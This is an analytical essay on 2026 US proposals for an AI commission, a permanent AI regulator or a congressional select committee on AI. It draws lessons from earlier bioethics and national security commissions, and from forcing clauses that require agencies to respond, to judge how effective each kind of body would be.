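The commission would evaluate a federal science or technology program if either of the two committees requested it, and it would monitor federal research and proposed rules for threats to human dignity. Agency heads would have to supply information but would not have to respond to its advice. The bill authorizes money through fiscal year 2031, which ends on September 30, 2031, a year before the commission closes. Congress would have to pass spending laws to provide those sums and fund the last year separately. Cruz and Warnock say the 2032 closing date would let Congress reconsider whether the commission is useful as the technology develops.

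### Baird's six-month commission

On September 12 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax." House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush legislation. Later that month the administration and six companies signed the voluntary accord on internal controls and audits.

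Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, made the most direct case for a commission on October 23. Zoë Baird is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and advised President Biden's Commerce Secretary on technology. She wanted Congress to create a commission quickly and give it six months to make a first report, so that the new Congress would be ready to legislate by spring. Its members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and the private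 sector, among them AI developers. It would answer four questions:

- What is the federal government's role, what can it already do, and what abilities does it urgently need to build?
- What are the responsibilities of companies that develop or use AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

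Baird thought Congress should immediately require independent reviewers inside AI companies and safety reviews by the government, without waiting for the commission's report. The commission would work out the longer-term system.

Baird relied on two precedents. After the Cold War, when some in Congress doubted that the country still needed the CIA, a commission proposed turning the intelligence agencies toward new threats such as terrorism. After September 11, 2001, the Markle Foundation, which Baird then ran, convened a task force on sharing intelligence while protecting civil liberties. The task force produced a detailed plan in six months, and agencies began to use it. The 9/11 Commission took up its ideas over the next 20 months, and they became law.

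The second precedent supports her view that an outside group can shape a reform quickly, but it is weaker support for a six-month government commission, because the group that finished in six months was private and did not need a statute or have to wait for party leaders to appoint members. Her spring deadline can no longer be met. If the new Congress created a commission in January 2027 and allowed 45 days for appointments, as two of the bills do, a six-month report would arrive in late summer. She did not say whether agencies should have to respond to the report.

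### A permanent regulator

Other proposals call for an agency with power to make and enforce rules instead of a fixed-term commission. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, September 11, 2026) proposes one with about five members and a chair, comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, headed the White House's regulatory review staff under Obama when it helped write the 2011 principles on emerging technologies, which told agencies to rely on existing authority where possible.

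Sunstein's proposed agency would investigate, require regular reports from AI companies, write rules and impose civil penalties, and the courts could review its decisions. It would also have emergency powers against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein was unsure whether it should license AI companies or take its funding from them, and he called the design preliminary. The agency might have to report on the risks within 90 days of its creation. Other proposals assign this kind of study to a temporary commission, but the agency would still exist afterward to act on the findings.

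Representative Ro Khanna, a member of the biotechnology commission, announced a plan on September 28 for a federal agency to write and enforce AI safety rules. Independent auditors would work inside every leading AI laboratory and report to the agency, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. His bill would also ban AI that improves itself without human input, at least until federal safeguards were in place. In an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, Khanna compared the agency to the regulators of electricity, nuclear power and aviation, and said it should be stronger than the Commerce Department's existing center.

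The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go further and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Delays in setting up the department would therefore hold up the companies, giving them a reason to want it working.

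Sunstein would prefer an independent agency, whose members a President could not dismiss over policy. But the Supreme Court has recently rejected that arrangement for most agencies, except the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. He thinks Congress probably can no longer create an independent AI regulator. As a substitute, a President could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, though nobody could enforce it.

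The ruling removes one of the main advantages of a permanent regulator over the current councils. In response, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) proposes that Congress write more of the policy into the statute. Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, wants an expert agency with its own funding, specific duties and firm deadlines. If the agency missed a deadline, a default rule would take effect automatically, as Congress arranged for hazardous waste. Under a forcing clause, by contrast, an agency can keep its old rules by doing nothing.

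An advisory commission largely avoids the constitutional problem because it does not enforce any law. But a President who disliked AI regulation could ignore its report as easily as he could dismiss the head of a new agency.

### Committees of legislators

By November, Democrats in Congress were mostly discussing a different kind of temporary body, a special committee of legislators. Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper asked both candidates for Senate majority leader to support a select committee, and one of them, Chris Van Hollen, agreed. Van Hollen's AI plan included a bipartisan joint committee of the House and Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Baird's own think tank, the Center for American Progress,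 also recommended a joint committee, to deal with AI that automates AI research, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*.

Congress can create such a committee by resolution, without the President's signature, which matters when the President opposes regulation. All three commission bills would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto. However, a committee has no outside members, and its legislators would work on AI alongside their other duties.

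Existing committees are the main obstacle to the proposed select committee on AI. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first.

In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel, but in November some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. On December 1 Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, noted that Schumer had not said where he stood on a joint committee. A commission would threaten committee chairs less, since it could not take over their bills.

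### The case against a new body

Some opponents of a new body want little or no regulation. Johnson argued that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the companies to understand AI, and he hoped that any safeguards would be voluntary. Trump said the companies would police one another because their survival was at stake. Johnson's argument works better against detailed rules than against a study, because a lack of expertise in Congress would also be a reason to create a commission of experts.

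People who accept regulation but would leave it with existing agencies make a stronger argument. The House's bipartisan AI task force favored an incremental, sector-by-sector approach to regulation (CRA, *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*, 2024). The FDA, for example, already knows medicine and would have to teach a new agency about it. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, made a related case in *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026). He has since pointed to disclosure and outside audits as measures that both AI companies and safety advocates support.

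Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework likewise relies on an existing agency. NIST would write the standards for dangerous systems, and government and independent experts would test those systems, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

This approach would save the time needed to staff a new organization. But it assumes that existing agencies have the people and legal powers to do the work, and that somebody will notice risks that no agency covers. The 2023 bill would have had a commission check these assumptions. Kornbluh pointed out that the FDA spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs, about 200 times the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing center.

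### Whether a commission would delay legislation

Lieu, Buck and Eshoo anticipated the worry that Congress would use a commission as a reason to wait. Their bill opens by stating that it should not "preclude any legislation" on AI before the commission reports. The statement has no legal force and could not stop legislators from citing an unfinished study as a reason to vote no.

Congress has a record of studying AI without legislating. Center for AI Policy's *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* criticized the House task force's report for coming after two years of deliberation and using the word "catastrophic" only once in 273 pages, in a footnote. Hickenlooper said in November 2026 that there had been too little progress since Democrats formed a working group and met with technology executives three years earlier. Both complaints concern groups of legislators, but a fixed-term commission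 could also let Congress study AI instead of legislating.

The timetable adds to the concern. If Congress passed S. 4046 in January 2027, the final report would arrive thirteen months later, in February 2028, a presidential election year. Models can change a great deal in that time. A new version of the 2023 bill passed in the same month would produce its final report at about the same time if the leaders filled every seat on schedule.

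Several sponsors of the commission bills do not seem to regard them as substitutes for rules. Lieu has his shutdown bill, and Obernolte wrote the main House bill on AI safety. Cruz has been helping revise an older Senate safety bill. In November, Jacobs and Representatives Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a law that would require safety plans and incident reports from leading developers and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions no preliminary study.

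A commission can delay a law only if Congress is otherwise ready to pass one. Congress did not create the commission proposed in 2023, yet it passed no comprehensive AI safety law in the following three years. The votes will still be hard to find, because most bills need 60 in the Senate and Democrats will have 56. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With the 259 House seats they had won by December 1, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin expected that an AI bill able to win that many votes might be too weak to be useful.

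A commission might be easier to pass because it would impose no duties on companies. That increases the risk that legislators who cannot agree on rules will settle for a study and claim to have acted. Baird's plan reduces this risk by asking for some safety requirements at the start, but those would face the same veto.

### The FRONTIER Act and the end of the session

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the House safety bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside audits. The bill would place the regulator inside the existing Commerce Department, where a new under secretary would license the auditors and the secretary could suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk."

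According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, as part of a larger package. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits of AI systems that help build new models.

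The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. That includes the two 2026 commission bills, the robotics and quantum commission bills, the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and start over in committee. The outline by Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer is not yet a bill, so this deadline does not apply to it.

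AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described an "uphill battle" for the incoming Democratic majority because of slow legislating and Trump's resistance. The Senate Commerce Committee, which received S. 4046 and the robotics bill, will pass from Cruz to a Democratic chair. Cantwell, its senior Democrat, could be that chair, and her six-part framework does not include a commission.

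## What made agencies act, and how the AI bills compare

The table compares the main review bodies since 1974 with the three AI commission bills, none of which Congress has passed.

| Body | Legal basis | Life | Survey mandate | Forcing clause | Partner council | Sitting legislators | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission | Statute, inside HEW | 1974–1978 | Mostly HEW | HEW only | None | None | HEW rules on human research; Belmont Report |
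| President's Commission | Statute, independent agency | 1980–1983 | All agencies | All agencies | None; an interagency committee later wrote the reply | None | Common Rule, 1991 |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | Statute, legislative branch | 1988–1989 | None | None | None | Twelve, on the board above it | No report |
| Radiation experiments committee | Executive order | 1994–1995 | Past experiments, plus a sample of current research | None | Eight senior officials | None | Open records, an apology, some compensation |
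| National Bioethics Advisory Commission | Executive order | 1995–2001 | Agencies had to report to it | None | Advised a White House council | None | NIH guidelines; no law |
| President's Council on Bioethics | Executive order | 2001–2009 | None | None | None | None | Ideas for a 2007 order on stem cells |
| Presidential Commission | Executive order | 2009–2017 | Human research, at the President's request | None | None | None | Data on 55,386 research projects |
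| AI commission | Statute, executive branch | 2018–2021 | None | None | None | None | Provisions in defense acts |
| Solarium Commission | Statute, legislative branch | 2018–2021 | None | None; three officials had to assess its report | None | Four | National Cyber Director |
| Biotechnology commission | Statute, legislative branch | 2021–2026 | None | None | None | Four | 25 recommendations enacted at least in part |
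| National AI Commission Act (H.R. 4223) | Bill, legislative branch | About two years after the last appointment | How agencies oversee AI | None | None | None required | Lapsed in 2025 |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act (S. 4046) | Bill, legislative branch | About 17 months | None | None; four departments would assess the final report | None | Four | Pending |
| Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act (S. 5130) | Bill, legislative branch | Until October 1, 2032 | Monitoring of federal science programs | None | None | None required | Pending |

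### The forcing clause and the life of the commission

Only the first two commissions had a forcing clause. HEW acted quickly on fetal research while the National Commission was open, and never finished the rules on people in mental institutions after the commission closed. But scientists were waiting for the fetal research rules, and no comparable group was pressing for the rules on people in mental institutions.

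Agencies could act without an open commission, and having one did not ensure that they would. The health department adopted rules on review boards after the National Commission had closed, and agencies missed their deadline on uniform rules while the President's Commission was still open.

Gray concluded that policymakers easily ignore advice that a commission issues just before it disbands, with little publicity and no follow-up. Both commissions' early reports tended to have the best chance of becoming policy. *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* came out in the last months of the President's Commission and still had wide influence, but its main audience was doctors, hospitals and courts, who could use it without waiting for a federal agency.

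Gray also found that careful reports fail when they have no clear target, or when the people who control any change have a stake in the existing policy and no outside group demands change. The proposals on research injuries and mental institutions both lacked outside support. In each case the department had a legal duty to respond but faced few consequences if it did nothing.

Former members and staff of the National Commission are a poor source on how much the clause mattered. When Gray asked them why the commission's reports had succeeded, none mentioned the clause. He suggested that the staff had come to take it for granted. His questionnaire also asked respondents to rate eleven influences on each report, but the list did not include a duty to respond. Respondents most often credited research and papers written for the commission (47 mentions across the ten reports) and its staff (44).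 The most common complaint was lack of time, with 25 mentions.

An Institute of Medicine committee gave the clause more credit, and thought the National Commission's success "might have been impossible" without it. The cases support a narrower claim, that the clause hurried a department that already had reasons to act and put recommendations before the public, but did not make agencies act when they were determined not to.

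### Partner councils and White House pressure

Councils of officials worked quickly when each agency could do its share alone. For example, the research agencies endorsed NIH's genetic engineering guidelines in 1976, and the departments in the radiation working group searched their own files in 1994.

Councils were slow or failed to agree when every agency had to accept the same text, as with the Common Rule and the EPA's rule for microbes. The radiation working group also had more senior members.

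A single official with the President's support can press agencies to act on a commission's proposals, as a case outside science policy shows. In 2004, after inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, President George W. Bush appointed a commission under former Senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman to examine the intelligence agencies. The commission made 74 proposals in March 2005. According to Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), Bush ordered agency heads to tell his homeland security adviser, Frances Fragos Townsend, how they planned to carry out each one. She then met with them often and pressed them on the proposals they resisted.

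One proposal would have combined three FBI divisions into a single security service and given the new director of national intelligence authority over its budget. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, opposed it. Within a year the FBI had a similar national security branch, and the Justice Department had a new national security division. Officials in both organizations told Tama that the commission's report caused the changes.

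Bush's order resembled a forcing clause because it required agencies to answer every proposal. But Townsend could challenge a poor answer and take the dispute to the President, whereas the 1978 clause let an agency refuse as long as it published its reasons. Clinton's bioethics commission had no one in Townsend's role. Such an arrangement lasts only as long as a President stays interested, and a President is unlikely to set one up for a commission whose subject he would rather ignore.

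### Survey mandates and sitting legislators

Requiring a commission to survey agencies produced knowledge more reliably than action. The President's Commission's first survey led the housing department to change its practice, but it did not lead the government to count its research subjects. The three national security commissions did not have to survey every agency, and Congress enacted more of their advice.

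Sitting legislators helped the Solarium and biotechnology commissions because they could sponsor the resulting bills, but they did not help the fiscal commission that President Obama created in 2010 to reduce the federal debt. Twelve of its 18 members were serving in Congress, and only 11 of the 18 approved the final proposals. Tama (2011) argued in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* that the commission's legislators faced the same party pressures as in Congress, and that Obama might have done better with respected former members of Congress.

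The subject may explain the difference. Republicans and Democrats had few partisan reasons to disagree about cyber defense, while the fiscal commission dealt with taxes and spending cuts. The legislators on the S. 4046 commission would consider unemployment support and job training, so they could face some of the fiscal commission's difficulties.

### Whether the successes were easy

Several of the commissions' successes required little change from the agencies. Most agencies already had rules close to the ones the President's Commission recommended, and HEW had a draft on fetal research before the National Commission met. The Clinton administration acted most on the radiation committee's recommendations where it didn't need a new law.

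Whether agencies acted seems to have depended more on whether a change cost money, needed a statute or threatened an agency's control than on how morally difficult the issue was. The National Commission's members disagreed deeply about abortion, yet their fetal research recommendations quickly became rules. Four commissions agreed that injured research subjects deserved compensation, but agencies still did not provide it.

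The FBI's reorganization is a counterexample, since its director lost a dispute over his own divisions. A commission can also contribute by recommending an idea that others have already proposed. Proposals for a director of national intelligence went back at least to 1971, but Congress created the post only after the 9/11 Commission recommended it in 2004. Tama found that most commission recommendations had earlier sponsors. In his view, a unanimous report from members of both parties made an old idea safer for politicians to support.

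### Studies of commissions in general

Thomas Wolanin published the first systematic study in 1975, tracing the government's response to 99 presidential advisory commissions from Harry Truman's presidency to the end of Richard Nixon's first term. *Commissions and Public Land Policies* (Hagenstein, 1977) reports that presidents supported significant recommendations from 68% of these commissions and that the government carried out significant recommendations from 58%. A commission could count toward these figures even if most of its advice was not followed. The sample excluded commissions that Congress and the President appointed jointly. In a 1979 book, Tutchings examined how the President, and then Congress, responded to more than 100 commissions.

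KPBS (2010) reported that Amy Zegart, a public policy scholar at UCLA, had analyzed every presidential commission over 20 years, on subjects ranging from Arctic research to major scandals. In later work she reviewed twelve major commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the September 11 attacks. Most reached similar conclusions about reorganizing the agencies, and the government carried out few of their proposals. Steven Aftergood, who studies government secrecy, told KPBS that his office held 50 years of commission reports on the subject, and that they had changed nothing.

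Tama examined all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). He also checked whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He used statistical tests and eight case studies to see which kinds of commission did best.

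The median influence rating was 2.95, with the 9/11 Commission highest at 4.61 and a commission on women in the armed forces lowest at 1.33. Tama found that commissions had more influence when they followed a disaster or scandal, when the executive branch created them, and when their mandates were narrow. A crisis weakens support for existing policy only temporarily, and presidents can appoint members faster than Congress can. Members' political credibility mattered more than their technical expertise. Commissions also had more influence when their members agreed on a report and promoted it afterward. More than two-thirds of the panels issued unanimous reports.

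The 9/11 Commission fits only part of this pattern. It followed a disaster, and its members campaigned for their proposals long after the report, but Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate.

Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, praised the book but questioned how it measured influence. Loch Johnson, who had worked for the 1995–1996 Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence, pointed out that a 2000 terrorism commission was rated higher than Aspin-Brown, 3.08 against 2.78, although the government adopted none of the terrorism commission's main proposals in the following year and a half. Each commission's rating was based on two to twenty interviews, with a median of six. Johnson was defending a commission he had served, but a rating based on two interviews is still weak evidence.

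Erik Dahl noted that Tama counted a reform once the government had adopted it, while Zegart asked whether agencies had carried it out. Tama agreed that this partly explained their different results, and added that the intelligence panels Zegart studied worked mostly in the 1990s, without a crisis to help them. The choice of measure also matters for AI, because Tama's two-year test would miss later reversals, such as those of some Solarium recommendations in 2025.

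*U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama 2013) extended the data to January 2009 and reported a 79% response rate. Tama's article based on it, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, adds that Presidents can use commissions to gain power over agencies, since many proposals put decisions under central control. The FBI case fits this account.

All three AI bills would create congressional commissions, and H.R. 4223 and S. 5130 would give theirs broad mandates. Tama's results would therefore predict modest influence for the commissions unless Congress passed the bills in response to a crisis. The Solarium and biotechnology commissions had the same disadvantages and still got many provisions into the yearly defense bill, though their own tallies are hard to compare with Tama's ratings.

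### Delay, and action that was already likely

The idea that politicians appoint commissions to put off decisions is old. Hagenstein quoted the journalist Elizabeth Drew's 1968 list of eight reasons for appointing one, which included postponing action while claiming to be working on the problem. During his 2008 campaign, Barack Obama called a proposed commission on the financial crisis "the oldest Washington stunt in the book," but he appointed his own fiscal commission two years later.

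Wolanin, however, ranked five purposes by how often commissions served them, and placed policy analysis first and managing or avoiding a difficult issue last. The ranking depends on his judgment of motives, which Presidents rarely state openly. Public opinion may still make delay attractive. *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Miller and Reeves, 2017) reports four survey experiments on how people react to different forms of presidential action. The results challenged the belief that the public finds commissions more credible, but suggested that a President can use one to look active and avoid a backlash for doing nothing.

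Tama found that commissions politicians set up to relieve pressure after a scandal led to more reform than commissions they set up to promote a policy. Bush, for example, wanted to take an awkward subject out of his reelection campaign when he appointed the Robb-Silberman Commission. A commission that politicians create to delay action can therefore still lead to reform. Whether public pressure lasts until the report appears may matter more than why they created it.

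The same finding makes it hard to tell whether commissions cause reform. A disaster can lead politicians both to appoint a commission and to change the law, and they might have changed it without the commission. Tama's statistical tests compare commissions with one another, so they cannot show how often the government reforms itself after a crisis without a commission. His interviews offer better evidence in individual cases. Before the Robb-Silberman report, for example, the White House had not considered such a large reorganization of the FBI and Justice Department. But people who worked on a reform may overstate the commission's importance.

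Agencies were already considering some of the changes that technology commissions proposed, so counting adopted proposals can overstate the commissions' influence. The count can also understate it, because legislators may give commissions the subjects on which they are most divided, and a low success rate may then reflect the subjects more than the commissions. Since we can't observe what would have happened without a commission, the most useful substitute is a record of agencies' responses, with dates and reasons.

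### The 1978 clause in the AI bills

Congress gave agencies 60 days to publish a recommendation from the President's Commission and another 180 days to decide on it, or 240 days in all. The table shows what would happen if Congress added the same time limits to each bill and enacted the bill on January 15, 2027. It assumes that each commission sends its reports to agencies on the last permitted day and that agencies use all their time. For H.R. 4223, it also assumes that leaders fill every seat by the 45-day deadline, March 1.

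| Commission and report | Agencies receive it | Publish for comment by | Decide by | Commission closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4223, interim report | September 1, 2027 | October 31, 2027 | April 28, 2028 | March 31, 2029 |
| H.R. 4223, final report | March 1, 2028 | April 30, 2028 | October 27, 2028 | March 31, 2029 |
| H.R. 4223, follow-up report | March 1, 2029 | April 30, 2029 | October 27, 2029 | March 31, 2029 |
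| S. 4046, first report | August 15, 2027 | October 14, 2027 | April 11, 2028 | June 14, 2028 |
| S. 4046, final report | February 15, 2028 | April 15, 2028 | October 12, 2028 | June 14, 2028 |
| S. 5130, last advice answered in time | February 4, 2032 | April 4, 2032 | October 1, 2032 | October 1, 2032 |

H.R. 4223 would work best with the clause. Its commission would have agencies' replies to the final report about four months before its follow-up report was due, so it could use the follow-up to list the refusals and rebut weak reasons for them. It would have to write the final report without all the replies to the interim one, though it could read the public comments. Replies to the follow-up report would come about seven months after the commission closed.

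The commission in S. 4046 would receive replies to its first report about two months before it closed. It would still be open when the public began commenting on its final recommendations and the four departments sent Congress their assessments. The agencies' decisions would come about four months after the commission closed. A commission that closed on the day of its final report would receive no replies to that report.

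The commission in S. 5130 would report every year, so agencies would have to answer most of its recommendations before it closed. They would have to answer a recommendation before the closing date of October 1, 2032, only if they received it by February 4 of that year. The commission could send its most important proposals early to get answers in time.

Adding the 1978 law's 60-day reply clause to the AI bills would require other changes. The 1978 law told the commission to send each report to every agency that its recommendations concerned, and the 60 days ran from receipt. H.R. 4223, as introduced, requires the commission to report only to Congress and the President, so an agency could argue that its deadline had not started. S. 5130 also states that the commission may not compel action, so its drafters would have to make replying a duty imposed by Congress rather than by the commission.

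The clause covers only agencies' own rules and policies, so it would add little to S. 4046, whose commission would mainly recommend laws. It would add more to H.R. 4223.

Congress could keep each commission open for at least 240 days after its last report, or have GAO collect and publish the agencies' replies. Neither change would guarantee that agencies reply on time. If they were as late as they were with the 1981 survey, they would answer H.R. 4223's final report in mid-2032, about three years after the commission closed.

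### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most AI risk arises in private companies. The health department could enforce its research rules because it paid for the research, but agencies lack that power over a company that trains a model with its own money.

Earlier reviews ran into the same limit with drug companies' studies of prisoners and with private genetic engineering. If a commission told an agency to regulate AI developers, the agency could satisfy the forcing clause by truthfully replying that it lacked the authority. That reply would help Congress find gaps in the law, but it would not change what developers did.

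Companies also hold much of the evidence an AI commission would need about how developers test their models and what happens when their safeguards fail. The human research commissions, by contrast, could learn a good deal from agency files. Of the three bills, only S. 4046 provides for subpoenas, but its commission would not study the control of advanced models. The commission in H.R. 4223 would depend on companies' cooperation.

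AI models can also change within a commission's term. In the example above, agencies would decide on H.R. 4223's final report more than 21 months after the law passed. Advice about a particular model or test could be out of date by then, but advice on which agency is responsible or what companies must report would probably last longer. The Common Rule needed no major revision for 26 years, partly because consent and independent review apply to many kinds of research. USDA's biotechnology rules held up less well because they depended on how developers made a plant. H.R. 4223's follow-up report would let the commission revise its advice once, a year after the final report.

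Tama's evidence comes only from national security commissions. He noted that changes to security agencies seldom affect most Americans directly, while the fiscal commission's proposals would have affected their standard of living and were bound to meet strong opposition. AI policy involves both kinds of question. A proposal on who tests models for cyberattack skills might resemble the Solarium Commission's work, while one on supporting people who lose their jobs to AI would be closer to the fiscal commission's.
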